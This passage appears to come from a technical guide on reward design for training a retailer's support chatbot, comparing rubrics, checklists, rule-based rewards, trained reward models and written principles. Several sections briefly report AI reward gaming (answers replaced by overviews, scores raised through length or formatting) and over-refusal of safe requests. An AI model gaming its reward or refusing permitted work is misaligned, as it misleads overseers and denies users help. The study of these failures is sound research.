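In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect with ten experts (dietitians and mathematics teachers) and ten lay users. Each person wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then revised them after reading three outputs. The researchers found drift again. The dietitians wrote no criteria about understandable wording before they saw outputs, and an average of 4.2 each afterwards. One dietitian added a ban on paleo diets and carb cycling after an output recommended them. But the instructions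 asked participants to refine or add criteria, which invites change, and the study didn't test whether the later criteria were better.

The study also found that after reading the outputs, experts, lay users and language models all began writing criteria about features the outputs happened to have, such as bulleted lists. This drift may produce a rubric that fits three sample answers instead of the standard. Language models were poor at identifying what was missing, and sometimes contradicted the experts. One model wrote a criterion requiring an answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out.

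The retailer's leads could write the rules they already know, grade about 20 varied replies, revise the criteria, and then regrade those replies. Later revisions can be more conservative. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), a language model uses experts' critiques to strengthen existing criteria and adds new ones only where the critiques expose a gap. *RubricCraft* (2026) automates the discovery step by comparing different attempts at the same task, without a user's grades.

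Some evidence suggests that criteria stabilise. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts made their criteria more descriptive during the first review, but made no major structural changes after talking to the chatbot themselves. A rubric may still need revision once training begins, as a later section explains.

### Choosing between code and a judge

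Participants in the EvalGen study wanted code to check formatting, counts, and phrases that an output must include or exclude, and a language model to check anything fuzzy. They also found code easier to trust because they could read and edit it, at least when it was short.

But code can consistently apply the wrong interpretation of a standard. All the participants wanted outputs without hashtags. One wanted the tool to ignore "#Nike" altogether, and another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same code, which checked for the hashtag character and matched only the second person's intention. Banned-word checks have a similar problem, so they are safe only for words that are wrong in every context. If the retailer banned "guarantee", the code would penalise "We can't guarantee delivery by Friday", even though the company wants that kind of honesty about limits.

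Scoring fairness and honesty requires a judge with the right documents. The judge can't tell whether a reply offers every permitted remedy without the rules and the order record. To score warmth, it needs less background but more examples.

Most rubrics will use both methods. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, describes work that combined code-checkable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open questions. The combination did better than either alone.

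### Weights and the rubric formula

*Rubrics as Rewards* uses the same weighted average as the missing-parcel rubric in the first section. As a formula, it is:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here c is 1 if the reply meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the absolute value of the criterion's weight. As before, a reply that avoids a fault earns that fault's weight.

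Suppose the retailer assigns weights of +4 to stating the refund deadline, +2 to acknowledging the problem, and −4 to promising something the rules forbid. The absolute values of the weights total 10, and a reply earns the last 4 points by not making a forbidden promise. A reply that states the deadline and makes no forbidden promise, but does not acknowledge the problem, scores (4 + 0 + 4) / 10 = 0.8. A reply that states the deadline and acknowledges the problem, but makes a forbidden promise, scores (4 + 2 + 0) / 10 = 0.6.

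HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, uses a different formula. It subtracts points for faults, divides the result by the positive points only, and raises any negative score to zero (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

| Reply | Weighted average | HealthBench formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States the deadline, no false promise | 0.8 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
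| States the deadline, acknowledges the problem, false promise | 0.6 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Does none of the three | 0.4 | 0 |
| Makes the false promise and nothing else | 0 | −4/6, raised to 0 |

For any one prompt, both formulas give the same point total on different scales. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so it computes the same advantages from either formula, except where HealthBench raises a negative result to zero. In the last two rows, this gives a useless reply and a harmful one the same score, so training does not favour the useless one.

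Weights also imply judgements that may be unintended. A reply that acknowledges the problem, gives no deadline and promises nothing false scores (0 + 2 + 4) / 10 = 0.6, the same as the warm reply with the false promise. The support leads should decide whether they accept such ties. If a false promise should always score worse than saying nothing useful, its penalty has to exceed 6, the total available for good behaviour. Roy and colleagues offer two other fixes: a cap on the score, or a rule that good qualities cannot compensate for a particular failure.

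Simple weights may be enough to begin with. *Rubrics as Rewards* used four: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, step by step

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of an organisation, in this case OpenAI, using its own written rules as a reward. OpenAI wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests in a particular manner and to answer safe requests that merely sound dangerous. Human labelling had caused problems. For example, when ranking replies to people who mentioned self-harm, some annotators preferred replies with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere.

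The researchers started from a policy that assigns each kind of request one of three responses. In a hard refusal, the model briefly apologises and says it can't help. In a soft refusal, used for people in distress, it acknowledges their feelings but still declines to describe methods of self-harm. The model should comply with safe requests.

They then broke these responses into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "Response contains a short apology" or "Response contains judgmental language". Rules specify which combinations of propositions are ideal, less good or unacceptable. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, a polite refusal is ideal, a judgmental one is less good, and compliance is unacceptable. For a safe request, a refusal is unacceptable. The retailer could use the same structure, where "Declines the refund" might be ideal 40 days after delivery but unacceptable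 10 days after delivery.

A language model graded each proposition, and the reward used the probability it gave to "yes" rather than a yes-or-no answer. The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand to refine the grader's prompts. The largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, was right 93.6% of the time on average, compared with 74.8% for the next largest.

The next step was to fit the weights. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model generated four replies: one ideal, two with faults, and one with forbidden content. The rules already ranked these replies, so people didn't have to. The researchers also had a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness alone, and they added the rules to its score:

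total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_N φ_N

Each φ is the probability that a proposition is true, or that the reply belongs to a class such as "ideal". To choose the weights, the researchers minimised a loss over pairs of replies:

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of worse reply − total reward of better reply)

If the better reply has a total of 2.5 and the worse one 2.0, the loss is 0.5. The loss is zero when the better reply leads by at least 1. Each type of response had only about 20 weights, so a laptop could fit them in minutes, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

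Finally, the researchers trained the policy on the total reward with PPO. They compared it with a policy trained only for helpfulness and with one also trained on human safety labels for the same prompts. Members of the research team graded the replies without knowing which model had produced them.

| Training | Replies without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
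| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules gave the best balance, but the human labels produced the safest model, so a company that can't tolerate any forbidden replies might prefer that model (second row). The rules' advantage over helpfulness training alone looks small here, but it was much larger on a separate set of unsafe requests, where an automatic check found 96.0% of replies acceptable with the rules and 69.3% with helpfulness training alone. That check used the same kind of propositions as the reward, so it may share some of the reward's mistakes.

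The first model trained on human labels refused every safe request in the evaluation, because only a third of the safe-request examples included a refusal as a bad answer. The researchers corrected the data by hand before making the comparison with human labels. With rules, they could have changed the reward without collecting labels again.

Weights set by hand did worse than fitted ones. On a smaller policy, 76.7% of refusals had the ideal style with fitted weights, compared with 2.9% with a simple set of hand-chosen weights. Multiplying the hand-chosen weights by ten raised the figure to 67.5%, so the original weights were probably too small relative to the reward model's score. A retailer that adds rule points to a learned score should check that the two are on comparable scales.

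The method also needed human judgement beyond the 518 labels, since people had already written the policy and supplied the helpfulness comparisons. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that rules are harder to write for subjective tasks such as judging an essay, and suggest using rules for specific requirements and human preference data for the rest. That division would suit the retailer, which could use rules for false promises and a learned score for warmth.

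### Rubrics against a single overall mark

*Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from the data company Scale AI, tested whether written criteria improve on asking a judge model for a mark out of ten. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions, sampling 16 responses per prompt. GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

In one baseline, the judge gave a mark from 1 to 10 with no further guidance. In another, it was also given a reference answer. The rubric versions used criteria written for each question. The "explicit" version combined them using the weighted average above. In the "implicit" version, the judge read all the criteria and then gave one mark for the whole response. The implicit version did best overall, with relative gains over the unguided baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

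In a further experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric rows use the implicit version.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall mark | 23.9% |
| Overall mark with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Machine-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
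| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Adding a rubric raised the score by 8.1 points without a reference answer and by 4.2 points with one. The reference answer therefore accounts for much of the gain, and a company with good past replies should use them as reference answers whichever method it chooses. The most successful version produced a single overall mark, so the study is better evidence for giving the judge written criteria than for adding up separate marks. HealthBench grades with rubrics, which may favour models trained on them. GPQA-Diamond, where the gain was smaller, doesn't have that problem, but it tests science knowledge rather than writing quality.

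The explicit version lets the retailer decide how heavily to penalise a false promise, an advantage that the scores don't measure. In the implicit version, the judge decides.

A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", performed worse than criteria written for each question, because it missed particular requirements and common mistakes. A company that relies on a single style guide could have the same problem. The retailer could write a rubric for each common type of message, such as refunds or missing parcels, rather than for every message, and add a few shared criteria.

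In another set of runs, changing the details of the rubric moved the score by at most 2.3 percentage points. The full rubric scored 37.2%. Removing the pitfalls left the score unchanged, removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The researchers suspect that the machine-written pitfalls were too generic to help, since anticipating a model's likely mistakes often takes human experience. The retailer's complaints file would be a better source of pitfalls.

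Scale AI, which sells rubric-based training, also gives an example of how a company might use it. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 51 legal cases, using a rubric that checked for correct statutes, facts and reasoning. The model's score rose from 71.79 to 79.49, compared with 76.92 for the much larger GPT-4.1. The test set had only 41 cases, and the scores match 28, 31 and 30 correct answers out of 39, so the lead over GPT-4.1 may be a single case.

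### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared written criteria with both trained reward models and an overall score. For each of 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations, a large model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions and gave each question an importance weight from 0 to 100.

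They tried two ways of writing the checklists. In one, the model read only the instruction. In the other, it also read answers of varying quality and listed the ways an answer could fail. Training on the second kind gave better results on two of three instruction-following tests and about the same on the third. This fits the EvalGen finding that people write better-informed criteria after reading outputs, though here a model read the outputs and wrote the criteria.

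The same large model scored the answer on each item 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where code could check an item exactly, they averaged its result, 0 or 100, with the model's average score. An answer that fails the code check can still score up to 50 on that item, so the retailer should use only the code check for a required refund notice.

The researchers used the weighted scores to choose the better of two answers to each instruction. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with DPO. For the baselines, they used the same training method but chose the better answer using either an overall mark from the same judge or a reward model. The reward models included Skywork, one of the leading models of the time.

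| Test | Before training | Overall mark | Skywork | Checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval (exact instructions, lenient scoring) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 77.3 |
| InFoBench (detailed instructions) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests, adjusted for length) | 36.2 | 33.4 | 41.5 | 37.1 |

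The clearest comparison is with the overall mark, which used the same judge without the checklist. Training with the checklist gave better results on all five tests, while training with the overall mark left the model slightly worse than before. The paper's title overstates the case against reward models, because checklists did better on following instructions but Skywork did better on both tests of general requests, and by a wide margin on AlpacaEval.

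On FollowBench, checklist training raised success on content constraints from 60.0% to 66.4%, and on style constraints from 87.3% to 90.7%. Training with the Skywork reward model lowered success on content constraints to 52.8% and barely changed success on style constraints, at 88.0%. The retailer might therefore expect a checklist to help more with what a reply must cover than with how it sounds.

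Checklists can also leave out obvious requirements. In early runs, the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, a form of gaming covered in a later section. The researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, contain no irrelevant material, and suit the context in tone. This breaks the rule against compound criteria, but a broad item can catch failures that narrow ones miss.

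Scoring took about four days on eight H100 chips. Using five marks per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and kept much of the benefit. The checklist scores were worse than the trained reward models at predicting which of two answers people would prefer. They were correct on 71.4% of comparisons about safety, compared with 93.0% for Skywork.

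## Training a reward model from comparisons or written principles

When support leads can't say why one reply is warmer than another, a judge has no written criterion to apply, but the retailer can train a reward model on the leads' choices between replies. If the retailer can put its standard into words, a language model can make most of those choices.

### Collecting the comparisons

The replies should come mostly from the model the retailer plans to train, because the reward model will be grading that model's writing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends generating four to eight replies per prompt, using several models and temperatures (a setting that controls how much the output varies). If the replies are all alike, the reward model learns very little from a choice between them. The prompts should be real customer messages, with extra examples of rare but costly cases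 such as disputed refunds.

The support leads are the natural labellers because they know the standard, but they also need the right information to judge replies. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Skywork-Reward-V2* while building open reward models for the company Skywork AI. Their starting model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. Adding data from labellers who saw only the conversation and the two replies raised the average by 0.4 points. When labellers also had notes on what a good answer to that request needed, the gain was 1.1 points. The gain was 3.2 points under a full protocol, which required labellers to use a search engine for factual claims and to have code run before judging it.

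The retailer's equivalents are the order record and the refund rules. Without them, a lead may choose a reply just because it sounds right. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that labellers may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

Asking for a one-sentence reason with each choice also helps. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write a critique before choosing between two answers. With only two options, a model can easily pick the right one for a bad reason. In one example, the model called two answers about the French Revolution factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. A person had also preferred the first, but because the second contained errors. By the paper's measure, about 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with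 a flawed critique. Reward models were more accurate when training rewarded critiques for matching people's reasons as well as for reaching the right choice.

An ordinary reward model can't use these reasons directly. The retailer can still use them to find criteria that its rubric lacks.

### Ties and disagreements

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests having three people label each pair and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. A two-to-one split is 67%, so this rule keeps only unanimous pairs. If each lead independently picks the better reply 80% of the time, all three agree on just 52% of pairs, and the retailer discards nearly half its labels. The rule also removes pairs whose replies are close in quality, which the scorer will have to score more often as the policy improves.

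*ResponseRank* (2025) treats the level of agreement between labellers as a sign of how strongly people prefer one reply over another. On a standard test of reward models, this method needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the final accuracy of ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

A simpler option is to use the vote share as the target in the Bradley–Terry loss. If two of three leads prefer reply A, the target is 2/3 instead of 1, and the loss is lowest when A scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) higher than B. For a tie, the target is 1/2, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

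This treats a split vote as a matter of degree, which is wrong if the leads have different standards. If one lead nearly always prefers the shorter reply and another the more apologetic one, the retailer should decide which it wants and relabel those pairs. Otherwise the reward model will learn a compromise that nobody chose.

### How small the reward model can be

Liu and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on the same 26 million pairs, which makes the effect of size unusually easy to see. The table includes results on the hard part of RM-Bench, which pairs a correct but plain answer with a wrong one that is longer or better formatted, so guessing would score 50%.

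| Reward model | Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | RM-Bench, hard part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier leading open model | 70 billion | 73.8 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-V2 on Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-V2 on Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-V2 on Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-V2 on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 85.8 | 86.5 |

With good data, a model of 1.7 billion parameters had a higher average than one about 40 times its size. The smallest model did little better than guessing on the hard part of RM-Bench, although its average looks respectable. That is a serious weakness in a training signal, because a policy could raise its score with length and formatting alone. The two 8-billion-parameter models differ by 16 points on the same test, so the retailer should try more than one base model.

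Even smaller models can work for some subjects. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, trained specialists with 400 million parameters. The reasoning specialist picked the better answer 91.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for a 70-billion-parameter reward model. On general chat, the category closest to the retailer's tone problem, the small model reached only 78.8%, against 89.7% for the large one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Pan's models read both answers together and pick one, while official scores on this benchmark come from models that score one answer at a time. Ranking eight replies in pairs could take 28 comparisons.

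A model of a few billion parameters therefore seems reasonable. The retailer could start from a released reward model, which already scores answers for general quality, and continue training it on the leads' comparisons.

### Training and holding out prompts

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises going through the data only once, because reward models overfit very quickly. It describes 68–75% accuracy on held-out pairs as good and warns that a higher figure often means the model has learned quirks of the labelling. That range is close to the rate at which InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another. If the retailer's leads agree 85% of the time, the retailer should expect higher accuracy from its reward model. The guide also recommends checking the correlation between score and response length, and adding a length penalty if it exceeds 0.3.

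The retailer should set aside whole prompts, with every reply to them, before training. If it splits the data by pair instead, replies to the same customer message can end up in both the training and test sets, and the test will partly measure what the reward model has memorised. With 500 held-out pairs, a measured accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

Liu and colleagues used their best human labels mainly to check the reward model. In the first stage, language models labelled the training pairs and people labelled the validation pairs. After each round, the researchers looked for unlabelled pairs similar to the validation pairs that the reward model handled badly. If the model gave the correct choice a probability p of 50% or less, they retrieved eight similar pairs. Otherwise, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a pair that the model got right with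 60% confidence led to four new pairs and one at 90% led to one. The retailer could use the same rule to decide which replies its leads should compare next.

### How many comparisons are enough

Published datasets vary widely in size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes final datasets of 100,000 to 500,000 pairs, with each human comparison costing $2 to $5. *RightDiff* (2026), which trains a reward model that writes out its judgements, used 50,000 comparisons for supervised training. For reinforcement learning, it used another 5,000, all borderline pairs that the model had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

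These projects' reward models had to cover chat, mathematics and code together. A company teaching one standard for one kind of conversation probably needs far fewer comparisons. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 to teach a style, which would cost $10,000 to $25,000 at the guide's prices.

Quality also seems to matter more than quantity. In an early version of the Skywork project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs failed to improve on the starting model, but about 290,000 carefully filtered pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model. In a separate comparison, filtering the new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled improved their result by 0.9 points.

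Liu and colleagues also note that in related research, more data kept improving reward models on objective preferences but not on subjective ones. If the same is true of tone, the retailer will reach a point where more labels stop helping. It can check by training on a quarter, a half and all of its comparisons and testing each model on the same held-out prompts. If the last doubling adds almost nothing, the leads' time is better spent on the kinds of message the model still gets wrong.

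### Edits, ratings and customers' replies

The retailer may already have thousands of judgements in its records. When a support agent rewrites a draft before sending it, the draft and the rewritten reply form a preference pair. Customers also judge replies through their ratings and their reactions in the next message.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a reward model entirely from reactions of this last kind, using a public collection of chatbot conversations. They first examined 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

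A language model then sorted each follow-up into one of five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, with a neutral level for unclear cases. The researchers relabelled neutral messages as positive when they were close in topic and position to a positive one, which added about 12,300 examples. They also looked for complaints about justified refusals and corrected 572 of those labels. After dropping the remaining neutral cases, they had 186,000 examples.

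These examples are single answers with a level of satisfaction, not pairs, so the researchers didn't use the Bradley–Terry loss. With the neutral level gone, four levels remain. The model estimates the probability that an answer belongs above each of the lower three, and the score is

R = 1 + P(above level 1) + P(above level 2) + P(above level 3)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this number means the same thing across prompts, because it is the expected level of satisfaction. A retailer could send every reply that scores below 2 to a person.

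The resulting 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as several older reward models trained on preference pairs, and better than all of them on the hard part of RM-Bench (69.7%). The comparison left out the newer Skywork models. One of these, which uses the same base model, scored 70.1% on the hard part of RM-Bench and did clearly better on the other tests, though it was trained on 26 million pairs. These results suggest that user reactions can provide usable labels, but that they don't yet match the best curated data.

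The reward model also worked for training. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write eight answers per prompt, then trained it with DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 when it kept writing new answers during training, but only to 58.6 with answers written in advance. The researchers didn't try full reinforcement learning, which would be a harder test of the reward model.

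The effect of the 572 corrected labels is the most useful warning for a company. They make up about 0.3% of the data, but without them the reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal to a harmful answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. The correction also made the model worse on harmless requests, which the paper does not discuss. The model preferred the helpful answer 97.0% of the time without the correction and 72.0% with it.

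Customers' reactions are a poor measure of whether a retailer's model replied accurately or fairly. A customer may be furious when the model correctly refuses a late refund, or thank it for a delivery date that it invented. Customers can't see the company's rules, and most satisfied ones leave without commenting. Ratings have the same faults and don't show which part of a reply the customer disliked.

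Edits are better evidence because the agent knows the rules, but an unedited draft may only mean the agent was busy. A person has changed only the edited reply in each pair, so a reward model could learn to favour typing errors or an agent's usual sign-off. One of the datasets behind *RightDiff* contains programs with deliberately planted bugs, and its makers avoided a similar problem by removing comments that would have revealed which version was broken. The retailer should likewise remove signatures and correct spelling in both versions before training.

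### Replacing human labels with written principles

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) showed that a short list of written rules could replace human labels identifying harmful outputs. The company wanted a chatbot that would decline harmful requests without being evasive.

The method has two phases. In the first, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune the original model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers, and a language model picks the better one in each pair according to a principle. The developers train an ordinary reward model on these preferences and use its scores for reinforcement learning.

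*Constitutional AI* lists faster revision of the objective among its aims, since a change no longer requires new human labels. But people still judged helpfulness, so the method only partly replaced human feedback.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) then trained models for summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using either human preferences or a language model's. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The results were comparable on all three tasks. AI feedback improved on supervised fine-tuning even when the labeller was the same size as the policy, and even when it was the same model. In a further variant, the researchers skipped the reward model and had a language model score each answer directly during training. This variant, essentially the prompted judge of the previous sections, did better than the usual version with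 AI labels.

These results seem to conflict with the 0.1-point gain from unaided AI filtering in the Skywork project, but the tasks may explain much of the difference. Most language models already have a good idea of what makes a summary good or a reply harmless. Liu and colleagues were trying to improve an already strong reward model on harder distinctions. Without instructions or examples, a language model can't know how much warmth a retailer wants, so its choices are weak evidence of the retailer's standards.

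Lambert describes how AI feedback later spread from preference pairs to automatic evaluation and then to rubric rewards. Large laboratories still train on written standards. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic uses a form of Constitutional AI to shape its assistant's character, and that OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, a document listing desired behaviour. Neither company has published its full method.

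### RewardAnything: a scorer that reads the standard

In Constitutional AI, the reward model learns the principles during training, so changing one requires new AI labels and retraining. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model that avoids this by taking the principle as input, along with a prompt and a group of replies. The model writes brief reasoning, scores each reply from 1 to 5, and ranks them all.

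The researchers wrote 200 principles covering content, structure, logic, style (47 principles) and tone (36). One is to give higher scores for an encouraging and helpful tone. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for testing, so the test measures how well the model applies standards it wasn't trained on.

For each training example, language models wrote replies intended to follow a principle. Four large models, including GPT-4.1, then scored and ranked the replies, and an algorithm kept the longest ordering that enough of these models supported, for example three of the four. This produced about 4,000 examples, equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs, without human labels.

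The reward model itself was trained with GRPO. For each example, it wrote a group of evaluations, and those closest to the agreed ranking received the highest rewards. Large mistakes reduced the reward more than small ones. For example, if the true scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two replies reduces the reward more than swapping the last two.

Two people checked every ranking for the test, RABench, and the researchers kept only those both accepted. That left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. The table gives accuracy at picking the better reply in a pair.

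| Scorer | Tone | Style | All principles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An earlier Skywork reward model (8B) | 64.5% | 64.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, with no extra training | 74.6% | 70.7% | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything (8B, built on Qwen3-8B) | 82.2% | 82.1% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.6% | 82.2% | 82.5% |

An 8-billion-parameter model that a company can run on a consumer graphics card matched GPT-4.1 at applying new principles, including ones about tone. Its accuracy depended on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data instead of GRPO gave 62.3%, lower than with no training. Training on pairs instead of ranked lists gave 73.2%, and leaving out the written reasoning gave 73.9%.

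But the reference rankings came from the same four language models that RewardAnything learned from. GPT-4.1 was one of the four, so its score is probably inflated too. The two human checkers only had to decide whether a ranking was acceptable, which is easier than producing the same ranking independently. So the test shows that RewardAnything can apply a principle as other strong models would, which is weaker evidence than agreement with a company's own staff.

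The wording of the principle also made a large difference. On the hard part of RM-Bench, an instruction to focus only on correctness gave 82.5% accuracy, and one that put correctness first and used length to settle ties gave 81.6%. Accuracy was notably lower when the principle gave correctness and length equal importance. Simply listing goals, as in "accurate and detailed", could do worse than a vague request for good responses. The retailer should therefore write its priorities into the principle, for example: "Always prefer the reply with correct refund information, even if it is curt. If both replies are correct, prefer the warmer one."

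An example from the paper shows why the order of priorities matters. The principle called for gentle teasing, and the prompt was a question about how to steal a PlayStation. RewardAnything gave 5 to a playful reply that advised against it, 2 to a reply with a playful opening followed by practical steps for the theft, and 1 to a serious refusal that suggested legal alternatives. These scores roughly followed the principle, which didn't specify that refusing to help with theft matters more than tone, something any support lead would take for granted.

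In a case study, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with one written principle and no preference data. They wanted the model to refuse harmful requests gently, suggest alternatives, and stop refusing harmless requests. The principle was not among the original 200 principles. They ran GRPO on 2,000 prompts with RewardAnything as the only source of reward, then repeated the run with a Skywork reward model instead.

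The model trained on the principle refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the original model or the Skywork-trained one. It still refused most harmful requests, and more of its refusals were sympathetic and offered an alternative. GPT-4.1 also rated its general writing quality higher, but GPT-4.1 had helped to produce the reward model's training labels, so its ratings may favour the same qualities that the reward model does. The case study is still close to what the retailer wants, since nobody labelled any replies for it.

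The method also suits GRPO because the model scores a whole group of replies in one call, whereas comparing ten replies in pairs can take 45 calls. Its scores depend partly on which other replies are in the group, but this does little harm because GRPO uses only the differences within a group. The researchers haven't tested how far small changes in phrasing affect the scores.

### DeepSeek's reward model, which writes its own principles

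*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model developed at DeepSeek. The model reads the question and the answers, writes principles suited to that case, criticises each answer against them, and scores each answer from 1 to 10.

A preliminary test showed why models need training to write good principles. When GPT-4o wrote its own principles before scoring, its accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. With only the principles that had led to correct scores, its accuracy rose to 77.8%. For Gemma-2-27B, an open model, accuracy was 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with its own, and 68.0% with the filtered ones.

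The researchers therefore trained Gemma-2-27B to write better principles. They first fine-tuned it on its own successful evaluations, leaving out questions it always got right. They then used GRPO, with a reward of 1 when the model gave the highest score to the answer people preferred and −1 otherwise.

DeepSeek-GRM can also judge more accurately by scoring the same answers several times. It produces different principles on each attempt, and the researchers add up the scores. With 32 attempts, an answer's total can range from 32 to 320, which makes ties much less likely. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 67.9 over four benchmarks with one sampled attempt, 71.0 with 32, and 72.8 when a second model chose the best half of the attempts. A conventional reward model trained on compatible data averaged 68.6.

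Results from the later Skywork models suggest that better data can matter more than this extra reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama averaged about 86 on the same four benchmarks, though it gives each answer only a single number and writes no reasoning.

A more basic drawback of DeepSeek's approach for a house standard is that the model writes the principles itself, based on what it learned about quality from general preference data. If the retailer wants shorter and less apologetic replies than most people prefer, it needs a scorer that accepts principles the retailer has written. DeepSeek's training method could still help a company that has many comparisons but no written standard, because the principles the model writes might show what the support leads have been rewarding.

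### Open Character Training: a written character without a scorer

Maiya and colleagues trained a model on a written standard without using a reward model. They started with about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with these statements in its instructions, and the model they wanted to train answered the same prompts without them. They then trained the smaller model with DPO, using the larger model's answer as the preferred one in each pair and the smaller model's as the rejected one.

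In a second stage, the trained model generates 10,000 descriptions of itself, in response to prompts such as a request for a biography of its character, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tune it on this text so that it learns details of the character that the original statements did not cover.

They trained three small open models on 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately malicious ones. To test whether a character lasted, they started a conversation with an answer from the original model and had the trained model continue it. A classifier then tried to identify the character. Its score for Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.79 after the first stage and 0.95 after both. The trained models also kept their character better than prompted ones when users told them to stop role-playing. Another language model judged the trained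 Llama's replies more coherent than the prompted version's in 89% of comparisons, but the figure for Gemma 3 4B was only 57%.

Maiya and colleagues conclude that the training does not reduce general ability, except for the malicious character, but in their own tests Qwen 2.5 7B did worse on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids common falsehoods. It scored 54.7% before training, 47.4% as the loving character and 47.9% as an ethical one. Those drops are several times the reported margin of error. Llama's score as the loving character hardly changed, so the effect may depend on the model, but the retailer still has good reason to test accuracy after training for warmth.

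The retailer could use this method with its style guide and no labels, and the policy would have no scorer to exploit. But nothing grades the new mistakes the policy makes as it changes. All the models in the study have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the evaluation relied on automatic classifiers and judges instead of people. The method looks well suited to manner but poorly suited to rules such as a refund deadline.

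### Choosing between a judge and a reward model

| | Prompted judge | Principle-following reward model | Dedicated reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of replies to score | Low to moderate | High | Very high |
| Changes to the standard | Edit the prompt | Edit the principle | Collect new labels and retrain |
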